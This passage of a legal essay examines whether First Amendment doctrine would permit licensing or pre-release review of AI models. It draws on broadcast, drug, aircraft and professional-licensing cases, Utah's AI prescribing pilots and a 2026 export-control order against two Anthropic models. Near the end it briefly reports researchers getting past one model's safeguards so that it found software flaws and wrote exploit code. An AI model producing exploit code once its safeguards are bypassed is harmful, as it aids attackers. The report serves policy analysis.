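A year earlier, in *Near v. Minnesota*, the Supreme Court had refused to let the state shut down a Minneapolis newspaper for similar attacks on officials. The appeals court cited *Near* but reasoned that Shuler remained free to say the same things without a radio station. The Supreme Court would probably not have let Minnesota close the newspaper on the ground that its editor could still make speeches, so *Trinity Methodist* depends on treating a radio channel as a public privilege. The Supreme Court declined to hear Shuler's appeal and has never endorsed the decision's broadest language.

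Brinkley's case seems a better precedent for regulating chatbots after release than for reviewing them beforehand. Like Brinkley, a chatbot gives medical advice to strangers it can't examine. But the commission acted at the end of a licence term, after the public had heard his advice, and the court said the commission had not reviewed his broadcasts before they aired.

### Scarcity as a reason for licensing

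In *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States*, the Supreme Court considered the FCC's announced policy of refusing licences to stations whose contracts gave a national network too much control over their schedules. NBC argued that the FCC was only a kind of traffic officer for radio signals. The Court answered, 5–2, that Congress had also given the FCC the job of "determining the composition of that traffic".

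The Court rejected NBC's free-speech claim because radio, unlike other ways of communicating, "inherently is not available to all". If denying a license violated the First Amendment, every unsuccessful applicant would have a claim, and the government couldn't allocate channels. But the Court added that the issue would be "wholly different" if the FCC chose between applicants based on their political, economic or social views.

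Justice Frank Murphy dissented because he thought the statute didn't authorise the network rules. He agreed that the government had to ration radio, but he thought events in Europe had shown that radio could be "a weapon of authority and misrepresentation". He therefore didn't want judges to give the FCC any power that Congress hadn't clearly granted.

The Court took the scarcity argument furthest in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). A Pennsylvania radio station had aired a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook, who had written a book criticizing the politician Barry Goldwater. The FCC told the station to give Cook free time to reply. Its fairness doctrine required broadcasters to cover controversial public issues and present opposing views, and related rules gave people a right to answer personal attacks.

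The justices who took part upheld the rules unanimously. If 100 people want licences and there are only ten frequencies, 90 will go without. The government may therefore treat the ten licensees as trustees for everyone else and make them share their airtime. The Court said that the rights of viewers and listeners, not those of broadcasters, were "paramount".

The broadcasters argued that channels were no longer scarce. According to the FCC's figures for commercial television, stations had taken or applied for 84 of the 85 channels in the ten largest markets, but 84 of the 561 channels in the 100 largest markets were still free. The Court answered that even where a newcomer could get a channel, existing stations had a head start that the government had given them.

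Lawyers who cite *Red Lion* to support broad government power over broadcasters often leave out the decision's limits. The FCC had not stopped a station from airing a programme or expressing its views, and the Court said that such a case would raise more serious questions. The Court also said it would reconsider the fairness doctrine if it led stations to cover fewer controversies.

### Carlin in the car

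In *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), the Court gave another reason for treating broadcasting differently. At two o'clock one afternoon in 1973, a New York radio station played George Carlin's comic monologue about words that nobody could say on the air. A man who heard it in his car with his young son complained. The FCC declared the broadcast indecent and put its order in the station's licence file, but didn't impose a fine.

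The Court upheld the order, 5–4, although the monologue wasn't obscene and adults had a right to hear it. The majority relied on the fact that broadcasts reach people in the privacy of their homes, often without warning because listeners tune in and out, and also reach children too young to read. Scarcity played no real part in the decision. The justices stressed that their holding was narrow and depended on factors such as the time of day, and the FCC later let stations air indecent material late at night.

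In *Pacifica*, the Court also read section 326 as denying the FCC any power to edit proposed broadcasts in advance, while allowing it to review completed ones. American broadcast law therefore doesn't include the power that reviewing a model's answers before release would require. The FCC has never had such a power, though film boards did, subject to the *Freedman* safeguards.

### Newspapers, cable and the internet

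The Court has repeatedly refused to extend these cases to other media. A Florida law, much like the rule in *Red Lion*, required newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised. Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the state legislature, invoked it against the *Miami Herald*. His lawyers argued that mergers and high costs had left most cities with one newspaper, so ordinary people had no real way to answer it. In *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court described this argument at length but, without mentioning *Red Lion*, unanimously struck the law down because the government may not tell editors what to print.

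Even broadcasters gained more protection in *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984), when the Supreme Court struck down, 5–4, a ban on editorials by public stations that received federal grants. The Court required the government to show that a restriction on broadcasters was narrowly tailored to a substantial interest, a test close to intermediate scrutiny. It noted that critics considered the scarcity argument obsolete now that cable and satellite television were available, but said it wouldn't reconsider the argument without a signal from Congress or the FCC.

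The FCC sent one in 1985, when it reported that the fairness doctrine discouraged stations from covering controversial subjects, since each programme could oblige them to give opponents free time. In 1987 Congress voted to write the doctrine into law, but President Ronald Reagan vetoed the bill, and the FCC stopped enforcing the doctrine later that year. The Supreme Court has never overruled *Red Lion*, though Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in 2009 that both it and *Pacifica* had been unconvincing from the start.

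In *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994), cable companies challenged the duty to carry local stations, and the government asked the Supreme Court to apply the lenient broadcasting standard. The Court refused because cable signals don't interfere with one another and a cable can carry far more channels than broadcasting can. The government also argued that both markets lacked competition. The Court replied that broadcasting's special status came from the physics of transmission, not the economics of the market.

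In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Court struck down a federal ban on sending indecent material to minors online. The government relied on *Pacifica*, but the Court found that the internet had none of the features that made broadcasting special: a history of extensive regulation, a shortage of frequencies when it began, and an invasive nature. Anyone could publish online, and users rarely came across indecent material by accident because reaching it took several deliberate steps.

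### Computing power and interference

A supporter of model licensing could argue that computing power is as scarce today as frequencies were in 1969. Few factories make the specialised chips that developers need, and a new data centre may wait years for a connection to the electricity grid. Most people who want to build such a model cannot, even if they have the skill.

This shortage is mostly economic. *Red Lion* left open whether economic scarcity could justify similar rules for broadcasters, but *Tornillo* rejected that argument for newspapers, and *Turner* based broadcasting's special status on the physical limits of the broadcast medium. In 1986 Judge Robert Bork of the federal appeals court in Washington pointed out that all economic goods are scarce, including the ink, delivery trucks and computers that newspapers need. If expensive equipment justified licensing speakers, the government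 could license newspapers too.

Refusing a licence also has a different effect in broadcasting than in AI. When the FCC turns down 90 of 100 applicants, it lets the public hear the other ten. AI developers can reach the public whether or not an agency holds back a rival's finished model. The hold may free some of the chips that would have run the model, but rivals could have bought or rented chips anyway. If the real problem is a shortage of electricity, a legislature can ration grid connections without reviewing what information about viruses a model can provide.

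AI systems can interfere with other people's communication, though. Thousands of agents could overload a public website, or send an agency so many generated comments that officials never see the ones people wrote. *Red Lion* offers some support for regulating such interference, because it compared radio licences to limits on sound trucks, the vans with loudspeakers that cities may restrict to reasonable volumes and hours. A cap on how many requests per minute an agent may send to a public server would be similar. It would apply whatever the agent said, and no official would have to examine the model before release.

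A model that helps hackers could be said to interfere with every network they attack, but only if "interference" means harm. That harm may well justify regulation, but the government would have to prove it as it would for any other medium, and the broadcasting cases would not strengthen its argument.

### Public property and public help

Brendan Carr, whom President Trump made chairman of the FCC in 2025, describes broadcast licences as a bargain. In an interview reported in Hindustan Times' *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC*, he said that stations get free use of airwaves worth billions of dollars and must serve the public interest in return. (Many owners in fact paid a great deal for their stations, but they paid the previous owner, not the public.)

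AI developers have had public help too. Federal agencies funded much of the early research on neural networks, and the Energy Department has offered federal land for data centres. Developers also trained their models on text that millions of people wrote without payment. One could reasonably think they owe the public something in return.

But the government has subsidised newspapers since Congress gave them cheap postage in 1792, and it can't use the subsidy to supervise what they print. In 1943 the Postmaster General withdrew *Esquire* magazine's low postal rate, worth about $500,000 a year, because he thought the magazine didn't contribute to "the public good". The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 1946 that Congress hadn't given him that power, and it saw serious constitutional problems with any law that would. *League of Women Voters* is more directly relevant, because the law in that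 case barred a public station from airing any editorial even if only 1% of its income came from the federal grant. The Court objected that the station couldn't use private money to pay for an editorial either.

These decisions leave room for narrower conditions. If a company rents time on a government supercomputer to train a model for medical research, the government can require the company to use the machine for that project. It could probably also require security checks on anyone who uses the machine. It would have much more trouble using the rental agreement to control a chatbot the company trained elsewhere. Spectrum is unusual because a station uses this public resource whenever it broadcasts.

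### A few companies in everyone's home

A few companies supply the models that more than a billion people use, and each decides what its model will discuss. A regulator could compare these companies to the cable operators in *Turner*. The Court noted that a cable operator controlled the wire into the home and could silence a competing channel "with a mere flick of the switch". This power helped justify requiring cable operators to carry local stations.

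The comparison may support some laws, but not pre-release review. Cable subscribers in 1994 usually had only one company to choose from, and their alternatives were to move house or put up an antenna. A person who dislikes one chatbot's answers can open another in a new browser tab. A phone maker that blocked rival assistants would have control more like a cable operator's, and *Turner* could support a neutral rule requiring it to let them in, which would give the public access to more models. Developers without that kind of control over access to their rivals are in much the same position as the *Miami Herald*, which dominated its city's news and still had the right to refuse Tornillo's reply.

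The Court has also upheld limits on who may own stations. In 1978 it let the FCC stop a newspaper from acquiring a station in its own city, citing the "limited broadcast spectrum". Competition law can deal with mergers between AI companies without relying on scarcity, because it applies to businesses generally, including publishers.

*Pacifica* is a more interesting comparison because it depends on how a medium reaches people. Carlin's monologue lasted 12 minutes, and the broadcast could not adapt to its listeners. A chatbot can talk to a child alone in a bedroom for hours, remember what the child said last week, and answer in a friendly voice. The concern about intrusion into the home that mattered in 1978 would therefore seem to apply more strongly to chatbots.

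*Reno* gives developers a good reply for most uses. A chatbot user opens the app, types a question and chooses to read the answer, whereas the father in *Pacifica* did not know what he was about to hear on his car radio. The reply is weaker for a companion app that sends a teenager unprompted messages, or a talking toy for a child who can't read. A court might let a state restrict those features even if it protected the same words in an ordinary chat.

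Even then, *Pacifica* would support only a modest rule. The FCC moved indecent programmes to hours when fewer children were listening, and adults could still hear them. SB 1119's default time limit for minors is closer to this than a licence for frontier models would be. *Pacifica* is also irrelevant to the main reason for reviewing those models, because it concerned families who might hear a broadcast by accident, while officials worry that a few adults will deliberately seek help with a weapon.

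### Choosing broadcasters and inspecting models

Broadcast licensing and model licensing also involve different decisions. The FCC has historically chosen which of several applicants should have a channel, and since 1997 it has mostly done so by auctioning new commercial licences. An agency reviewing models would decide whether each one is safe enough, so it could approve all or none of the models it reviewed in a year.

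This difference could favour the government. A safety agency does not need to compare the merits of two developers' answers, so it has less reason than the old Radio Commission to consider their opinions. Congress could also give it a more definite standard than "the public interest", such as a score on a hacking test. A developer could run that test itself, whereas a broadcaster in 1935 had only a vague idea of what would please the commission.

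Someone must assign broadcast channels, or nobody can use them, so the Court could uphold broadcast licensing without evidence that any applicant was dangerous. AI models work without a licence, so a system for inspecting them lacks this justification. The government would have to justify each refusal by the harm it prevented, and *Red Lion* does not establish how much harm is enough.

Companies generally can't sell a phone, Wi-Fi router or radio transmitter in the United States until testing has shown that it stays within the FCC's limits on radio emissions. This isn't generally considered a prior restraint, even though people use phones mainly to communicate, because the tests measure radio emissions rather than what people say. This part of communications law gives the best support for testing AI models before release. It would support a test of whether a model can hack into computers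 much better than a test in which officials read the model's answers about weapons.

### The renewal of ABC's licences

Defenders of fixed-term licensing can say that it lets officials correct their mistakes. A model that seemed safe in January may look dangerous in June, after users have found new ways to exploit it, and renewal gives the agency a regular occasion to check. The FCC also rarely takes a licence away, which seems reassuring.

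The FCC's recent treatment of ABC shows how much pressure an agency can apply without taking a licence away. In January 2025 Carr's predecessor dismissed complaints about the coverage or programming of stations owned by ABC, CBS, NBC and Fox. Within days, Carr revived the complaints about ABC, CBS and NBC but left the Fox complaint closed. The Fox complaint objected to the network's false reports about the 2020 election. In October 2026 the group behind it was still trying to get the full commission to consider it, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Tells FCC To Respond In Fox Philly License Case*. People on both sides of politics have therefore tried to use a station's licence against its news coverage.

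In September 2025 ABC suspended its late-night host Jimmy Kimmel for several days after Carr criticised his remarks about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk and suggested that stations could face consequences. On 27 April 2026 President Trump attacked Kimmel over a joke about Melania Trump. The next day the FCC told all eight ABC-owned stations to apply for licence renewal within 30 days. Their licences had been due to expire between 2028 and 2031.

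*Judge Halts ABC Early License Renewal Order* (Lindsay, 2026) quotes the FCC's letter, which based its demand for early renewal on the public-interest standard. The agency's lawyers said that it needed information for an employment discrimination investigation and that ABC's earlier answers had been inadequate. ABC (2026) replied in its complaint that until the day before, the FCC hadn't called for an early renewal in more than half a century. The complaint also quoted Carr's explanation of the order: "If you didn't take us seriously, now you should."

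In July, ABC streamed a speech by Trump about election security but didn't broadcast it on television. Trump called for ABC and NBC to lose their licences, and Carr said ABC's decision would be part of the review (Reason's *Brendan Carr Says ABC's Refusal To Air a Trump Speech Could Affect Renewal*, 2026). When Trump made a similar demand in 2017, Ajit Pai, then the FCC chairman, said the agency had no authority to revoke a licence over a particular newscast. The statute's public-interest wording was the same in both years. Thirteen former FCC officials from both parties objected to the ABC review. One of them, the Republican former chairman Mark Fowler, said issuing licences doesn't make the FCC "the speech police" (TV Tech's *13 Former FCC Officials Blast Agency for 'Threatening' Free Speech*).

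ABC sued in August, and on 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan stopped the early review while the case continues. She found that ABC was likely to prove retaliation for its speech. Trump had called 11 times in two years for the network to lose its licences, and Carr had treated this rhetoric as "his marching orders". The government argued that the court should wait, since the FCC hadn't refused any renewal. AliKhan answered that the review itself was enough to frighten "a broadcaster of ordinary firmness", because it could end with ABC losing its licences.

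ABC had already changed its programmes. According to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026), ABC's lawyers said the network wouldn't have streamed Trump's speech without the pressure. The network also put Kimmel's interview with a Senate candidate on YouTube instead of television, and its talk show *The View* stopped inviting candidates before the midterm elections. The injunction came three weeks after those elections and almost seven months after the renewal order.

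The ruling is preliminary, and the FCC says it conflicts with Supreme Court precedent. Government lawyers argue that an injunction would keep the agency from using "all the tools at its disposal" to check whether stations meet their legal duties (Hindustan Times' *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC station licenses*). A regulator needs some way to investigate licensees, and discrimination in hiring isn't protected speech. But neither *NBC* nor *Red Lion* allows the FCC to choose licensees by their political views, and AliKhan accepted that the agency may still enforce the law if it isn't punishing speech.

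The judge refused to bar the agency from all formal or informal pressure on ABC's editorial decisions, according to CBS News' *Judge temporarily blocks FCC from reviewing ABC's licenses after network alleged retaliation*. After the ruling, Carr told Fox News that the FCC would appeal and that it was "moving on dozens of different fronts against broadcasters", TV Tech's *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Striking Down ABC License Review* reports. One possible measure is applying the equal-time rule for candidates to talk shows, according to UA.News' *US TV regulator chief Carr vows to keep pressuring broadcasters*.

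A developer could be more exposed to this kind of pressure than ABC. A station normally has to renew its license once every eight years. A developer that released four models a year, and needed approval for each, would face 32 decisions in the same period. Each decision would come when a delay would hurt the developer most, since its rivals are also releasing models.

A precise safety standard would reduce the risk, but officials can still use a legitimate investigation as a pretext. The FCC said that it was reviewing ABC's hiring, not the jokes it broadcast. An agency with power over models could demand more security records from a developer a day after the developer's chatbot gave an unflattering answer about the president. The developer would then have to decide whether to change the answer while approval of its next model was pending.

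## Licensing of medicines, aircraft and professional advice

The FCC licenses companies whose business is speech, so officials who dislike a broadcast can threaten the broadcaster's licence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approve products, so advocates of model approval often prefer them as examples. Mark and Scher suggest borrowing from both agencies and from nuclear regulators, who issue one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. States also license doctors, lawyers and engineers, whose work is largely giving advice, and a general-purpose model resembles these advisers as well as the products that the FDA and FAA approve.

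### How officials approve drugs and aircraft

A drug company starts with laboratory and animal tests. Before testing the drug on people, it must send its plans to the FDA and wait 30 days, during which the agency can stop the trial. The company then usually runs trials in three phases, growing from a few dozen volunteers to thousands of patients. To win approval, it must show that the drug is safe for a stated use and provide "substantial evidence" that it works. The company can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it, however long the review takes.

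Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, doubted the safety of a sedative called thalidomide. She kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries, and in 1962 Congress ended automatic approval. Gottheimer's AI bill is closer to the 1938 law, because a developer could release its model if the NSA missed its deadline.

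An aircraft maker needs a type certificate for the design and a production certificate to build copies, and each finished plane needs its own certificate before it can carry passengers. The maker must show that the design meets published standards, many of them precise. For example, everyone on a full airliner must be able to get out within 90 seconds using half the exits. The FAA lets some of the maker's own employees check compliance on its behalf. Congress tightened supervision of those employees in 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. An agency reviewing AI models would probably depend on developers' staff in the same way.

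Drug and aircraft licensing laws rarely lead to free-speech disputes, because officials judge what a pill does to the body or how a plane behaves in the air. If the FDA rejects a drug, anyone may still publish the formula or criticize the decision. The government can therefore require the company to prove that its product should be approved, and keep it off the market while there is doubt. For speech, *Freedman* instead requires the censor to act quickly and bear the burden of proof. People who call for "an FDA for AI" usually want the developer to bear that burden, but a legislature can safely impose it only where courts treat the developer's activity as conduct rather than speech.

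Physical effects are only part of the explanation, because the FDA also reviews software that marks possible tumours on scans, which only gives information to a doctor. The maker sells it for one purpose, so the agency can count the tumours the software misses. Nobody can count errors that way for a model that people ask about subjects as different as rent control and Kant.

### What a company may say about its drug

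Pharmacists sometimes mix, or "compound", a medicine for a particular patient, such as a liquid version for a child who can't swallow pills. Running clinical trials on every mixture would be impractical, so in 1997 Congress exempted compounded drugs from the usual approval process, but only if the pharmacy didn't advertise specific compounded drugs. According to Oklahoma State University's summary of the case that followed, *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center (2002)*, the FDA worried that some pharmacies were manufacturing drugs on a large scale and calling it compounding.

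In *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down the advertising condition 5–4. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed that the government had to separate compounding from manufacturing, but she listed ways to do so without restricting speech, such as banning commercial-scale equipment (Drug Topics, *Despite Supreme Court ruling, compounding questions remain*). Regulating speech, she wrote, "must be a last — not first — resort" (Hull 2009, *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center (2002)*). Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought no milder measure would work. The dissenters also feared that advertisements would mislead patients about the risks. The majority answered that a label could warn patients that the FDA hadn't tested the drug, as the lawyers Kahan and Shapiro note.

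Nobody in that case challenged the approval requirement itself. An AI law could make the same mistake as the 1997 exemption, for example by excusing smaller models from testing as long as their developers didn't advertise them for security work. The law would use advertising as a stand-in for hacking ability, which an agency could measure directly.

The government may still use a company's claims as evidence of what a product is for. A firm that sells peppermint tea as a drink needs no approval, but the FDA can treat the same tea as an unapproved drug if the firm sells it as a cure for ulcers. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted similar reasoning in 2004. A state could likewise apply stricter rules to a model that its developer markets as a substitute for a doctor. But the Second Circuit limited this principle in 2012, when it threw out the conviction of a salesman who had promoted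 a narcolepsy drug for other conditions, because doctors could lawfully prescribe the drug for those conditions.

### Licences to give advice

Christopher Lowe ran an investment advisory company registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). After he was convicted of offences involving investments, the SEC revoked the company's registration and barred him from associating with any investment adviser. He kept publishing newsletters, and the SEC asked a court to stop him. The Supreme Court ruled for Lowe in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The majority avoided the constitutional question by relying on the investment adviser statute's exemption for genuine publications, which it applied to newsletters that gave every subscriber the same advice. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Lowe v. Securities and Exchange Commission (1985)* nevertheless treats the decision as reinforcing the presumption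 against prior restraint.

Justice Byron White, joined by two colleagues, did address the First Amendment question. He thought the government may require a licence from someone who personally handles a client's affairs and exercises judgement on the client's behalf. If there is no such personal relationship, he wrote, a licensing rule regulates speech itself. White's opinion isn't binding, but lower courts have often used his test.

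Some of those courts went further and treated whatever professionals tell their clients as a separate, less protected category of speech. The Supreme Court refused to recognise that category in *NIFLA*, the case on pregnancy clinics, and again in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Colorado forbade licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but let them support a minor who was exploring an identity or undergoing a gender transition. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who offered only conversation, argued that the state was dictating her views. The lower courts called the ban a rule about treatment, applied rational basis review and refused to suspend it for her.

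The Supreme Court reversed on 31 March, 8–1. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that Colorado couldn't turn Chiles's words into conduct by calling them treatment, and that the state had discriminated based on viewpoint. He also narrowed the argument that a law restricts speech only incidentally, which AI regulators will want to use. That argument works if the speech is closely tied to a separate unlawful act, or if the law applies for reasons unrelated to any message, as a ban on outdoor fires applies to someone burning a flag. It isn't enough that the law mostly regulates conduct. This weakens the case for an approval statute that covers many hazards when the agency's only objection to a developer's model is to the content of its explanations.

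The Court left ordinary licensing alone because licensing laws have traditionally tested people's qualifications, not their opinions. It also distinguished malpractice suits, in which a patient must prove that the professional's failure caused an injury. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, added that a viewpoint-neutral limit on medical speech would be a harder case. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, thought states should be able to ban a harmful treatment even when a professional delivers it in words.

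The Bloomberg Law opinion article *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* predicts many challenges to limits on what professionals may tell clients. NetChoice reads the conversion therapy ruling as also protecting AI systems' recommendations. That reading assumes a model's recommendation is protected speech, which a case about a human counsellor couldn't settle.

Chiles had a licence, but three appeals courts have recently ruled against people without one. In 2022 the Eleventh Circuit sided with Florida against a health coach who sold individual diet advice, reasoning that the state was regulating an occupation. In 2024 the Fourth Circuit let North Carolina require a surveyor's licence from a drone operator who wanted to sell aerial maps with measurements. In 2025 the Second Circuit ruled on a case brought by Upsolve, a non-profit that wanted to train volunteers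 to help New Yorkers answer debt-collection suits. The court accepted that the ban on unlicensed legal advice restricted speech, but it called the ban content-neutral and told the trial judge to apply intermediate scrutiny.

All three decisions came before *Chiles*. The Florida ruling now looks the weakest, since it relied on the kind of relabelling that Gorsuch rejected. The New York ruling is stronger, because the ban applies whichever side of an argument the adviser takes. *Chiles* doesn't settle whether a state can require a licence for the conversation itself, because Colorado conceded that an unlicensed life coach could lawfully give the same advice as Chiles.

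### Medical, legal and engineering questions

Lowe sent the same newsletter to every subscriber, while a doctor advises one patient at a time. A general-purpose model is available to everyone, like a newsletter, but it tailors each answer to the person asking.

If a woman asks a model whether ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, the answer could come from any reference book, and a state would have great difficulty requiring a licence to publish it. If she uploads her kidney tests, lists her tablets and asks whether to stop one, the exchange looks much more like a consultation. The developer would argue that it never accepted her as a patient and that the model told her to see a doctor, while the state would argue that she received a recommendation about her own tablets. Under White's test, the state has the stronger argument, at least if the model gave a definite recommendation.

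Law also separates general information from advice about a person's own situation. A model can explain how eviction works, but reading a tenant's lease and advising her to withhold rent is the kind of help that states reserve for lawyers. Engineering advice, such as a model's suggestion of a beam for someone's roof, often faces a later check. Many building departments won't accept plans for larger structures without a licensed engineer's seal, which a model can't provide.

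A model may pass the bar exam, but it can't hold a degree or complete a supervised residency, so requiring a professional licence would in effect ban models from giving advice on a person's own situation. People who can't afford a lawyer would lose the most, and their right to receive information is probably the best argument against such a ban.

Narrower rules are more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is providing the care, which is close to an ordinary ban on deception. Liability for faulty technical output may also survive. Courts have treated aeronautical charts as products because pilots use them much as they use a compass, and a builder who simply follows a load calculation uses it in a similar way. But a law that made models repeat the medical consensus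 on a disputed treatment would probably fail under *Chiles*.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has experimented with licensing an action by an AI system rather than the answers it gives. In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic, a health AI company, could use its system to renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls this the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country.

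The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title, commits the state not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice when Doctronic's system authorises a pharmacist to renew a prescription. The patient proves their identity and photographs the bottle, and the system asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It can renew drugs on an approved list for up to 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Doctronic also runs a free health chatbot, which had handled more than 14 million chats by the time the company applied. The agreement neither restricts the chatbot nor exempts it from any law.

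Under the original terms, a doctor would check the first 250 patients' renewals before they reached a pharmacy, the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, and then a monthly sample of 5–10%. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it was live. In April it called for an immediate suspension, saying that every refill requires clinical judgement. The state refused the next day, explaining in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still approving each renewal. Utah later removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. It also required each group of medicines to reach 250 prescriptions before moving to lighter review, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

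In October another company, Nolla Health, began using AI to diagnose acne from photographs and issue new prescriptions for eight creams and gels. At first, two doctors must approve each prescription. Nolla can apply for lighter review only after doctors have agreed with the system at least 95% of the time and it has never missed a warning sign that should have stopped it. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews. It also quotes American Medical Association head John Whyte, who doubts that AI can meet the standards that apply to human doctors.

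A prescription consists of words, but it legally allows a pharmacist to dispense a drug, so Utah can use terms that would be unlawful in a scheme for licensing speech. The state can end a pilot at any time and for any reason, and the company has no right to take part. Lakewood lost its case because its mayor had similar discretion over newspaper racks. Nolla's pilot is a closer case than Doctronic's because it also covers diagnosis. If Nolla's app only told users that they probably had mild acne and suggested a supermarket cream, a licence requirement would raise the question White discussed.

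The Doctronic agreement is harder to defend where it bars the company from mentioning the agreement in its advertising without the state's written approval. Utah has a fair reason, since patients might mistake the pilot for an endorsement. But the pharmacies in *Western States* also had to give up some advertising to keep an exemption, and the Court preferred a warning label. Utah added to the risk of confusion by announcing a "groundbreaking partnership", and a statement that it doesn't endorse the service would prevent most of that confusion.

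### Product safety or a licence to speak

A model-approval law could follow either pattern, depending on how Congress drafts it.

| Feature of the law | Closer to product safety | Closer to licensing a speaker |
|---|---|---|
| What needs approval | A defined use, such as prescribing drugs or operating a power station | Releasing a model that answers questions on any subject |
| What officials examine | A measured result, such as successful break-ins per 100 attempts | Whether the answers are accurate, balanced or suitable |
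| Standard for refusal | A published threshold | "Unsafe" or "not in the public interest" |
| Conditions officials may set | Monitoring, insurance, limits on what the system can operate | Topics to avoid, views to include, limits on advertising |
| Effect of a refusal | The developer must switch off one function | The public loses all the model's answers |

The last row is the hardest to apply to frontier models. A developer that hosts its model can switch off the hacking functions and leave the rest running, so an agency can treat those functions much as Utah treats prescriptions. A developer that publishes weights can't reliably do this, because users can restore what it removed. The agency would have to block the release of the whole model to control one dangerous use, even though people would also use the model to study history or draft a speech.

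## Whether agencies can block a model under existing statutes

No US statute requires developers to get an agency's approval before releasing a general-purpose AI model. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced a company to take two models offline. The department relied on export control law, which Congress wrote mainly for goods and technical knowledge that leave the country. This was the first US order against a commercial model already in use, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

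### The June directive

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners that use it to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers' prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

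Accounts of the next few days differ. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company refused. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

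At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could access either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that the requirement would last until Commerce sent another letter.

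Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that had been testing them, lost access too, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again. After reviewing the "diversion risks" (the chance that the technology would reach the wrong hands), he let a list of organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). The exception also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. It did not apply to Fable 5.

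Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Some press accounts put its return earlier, including TechSpot's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government for cutting off access*, which describes Fable 5 as already back with nationality checks while the order was still in force. Anthropic's dated announcements contradict this, and Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick publicly confirmed the end of the controls. Mythos 5 at first returned only for certain American organisations.

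By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company had also found that every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of the exploit. If that is right, the order did little to keep this ability from foreign attackers, who could have used other models throughout.

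### The statute and the is-informed letter

Before the 1940s, the United States restricted exports mainly in wartime and other emergencies, according to the federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit, 2022). The current statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, requires the Commerce Secretary to keep lists of controlled items and of foreign persons who may not receive them, and to run a licensing system. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out the details in the Export Administration Regulations.

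BIS can change the rules for everyone by publishing a new regulation, or it can send one company an is-informed letter, a private notice that the company now needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for particular Chinese customers. A letter takes effect immediately, so the company can't rush out a last shipment.

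Lutnick cited two sources of authority. The first was section 4817 of the Act, on emerging technologies essential to national security. It lets Commerce impose "interim controls", such as informing a person that a licence is required, which is what an is-informed letter does. But the section applies to technology that the government has "identified" through an interagency process with a period for public comment.

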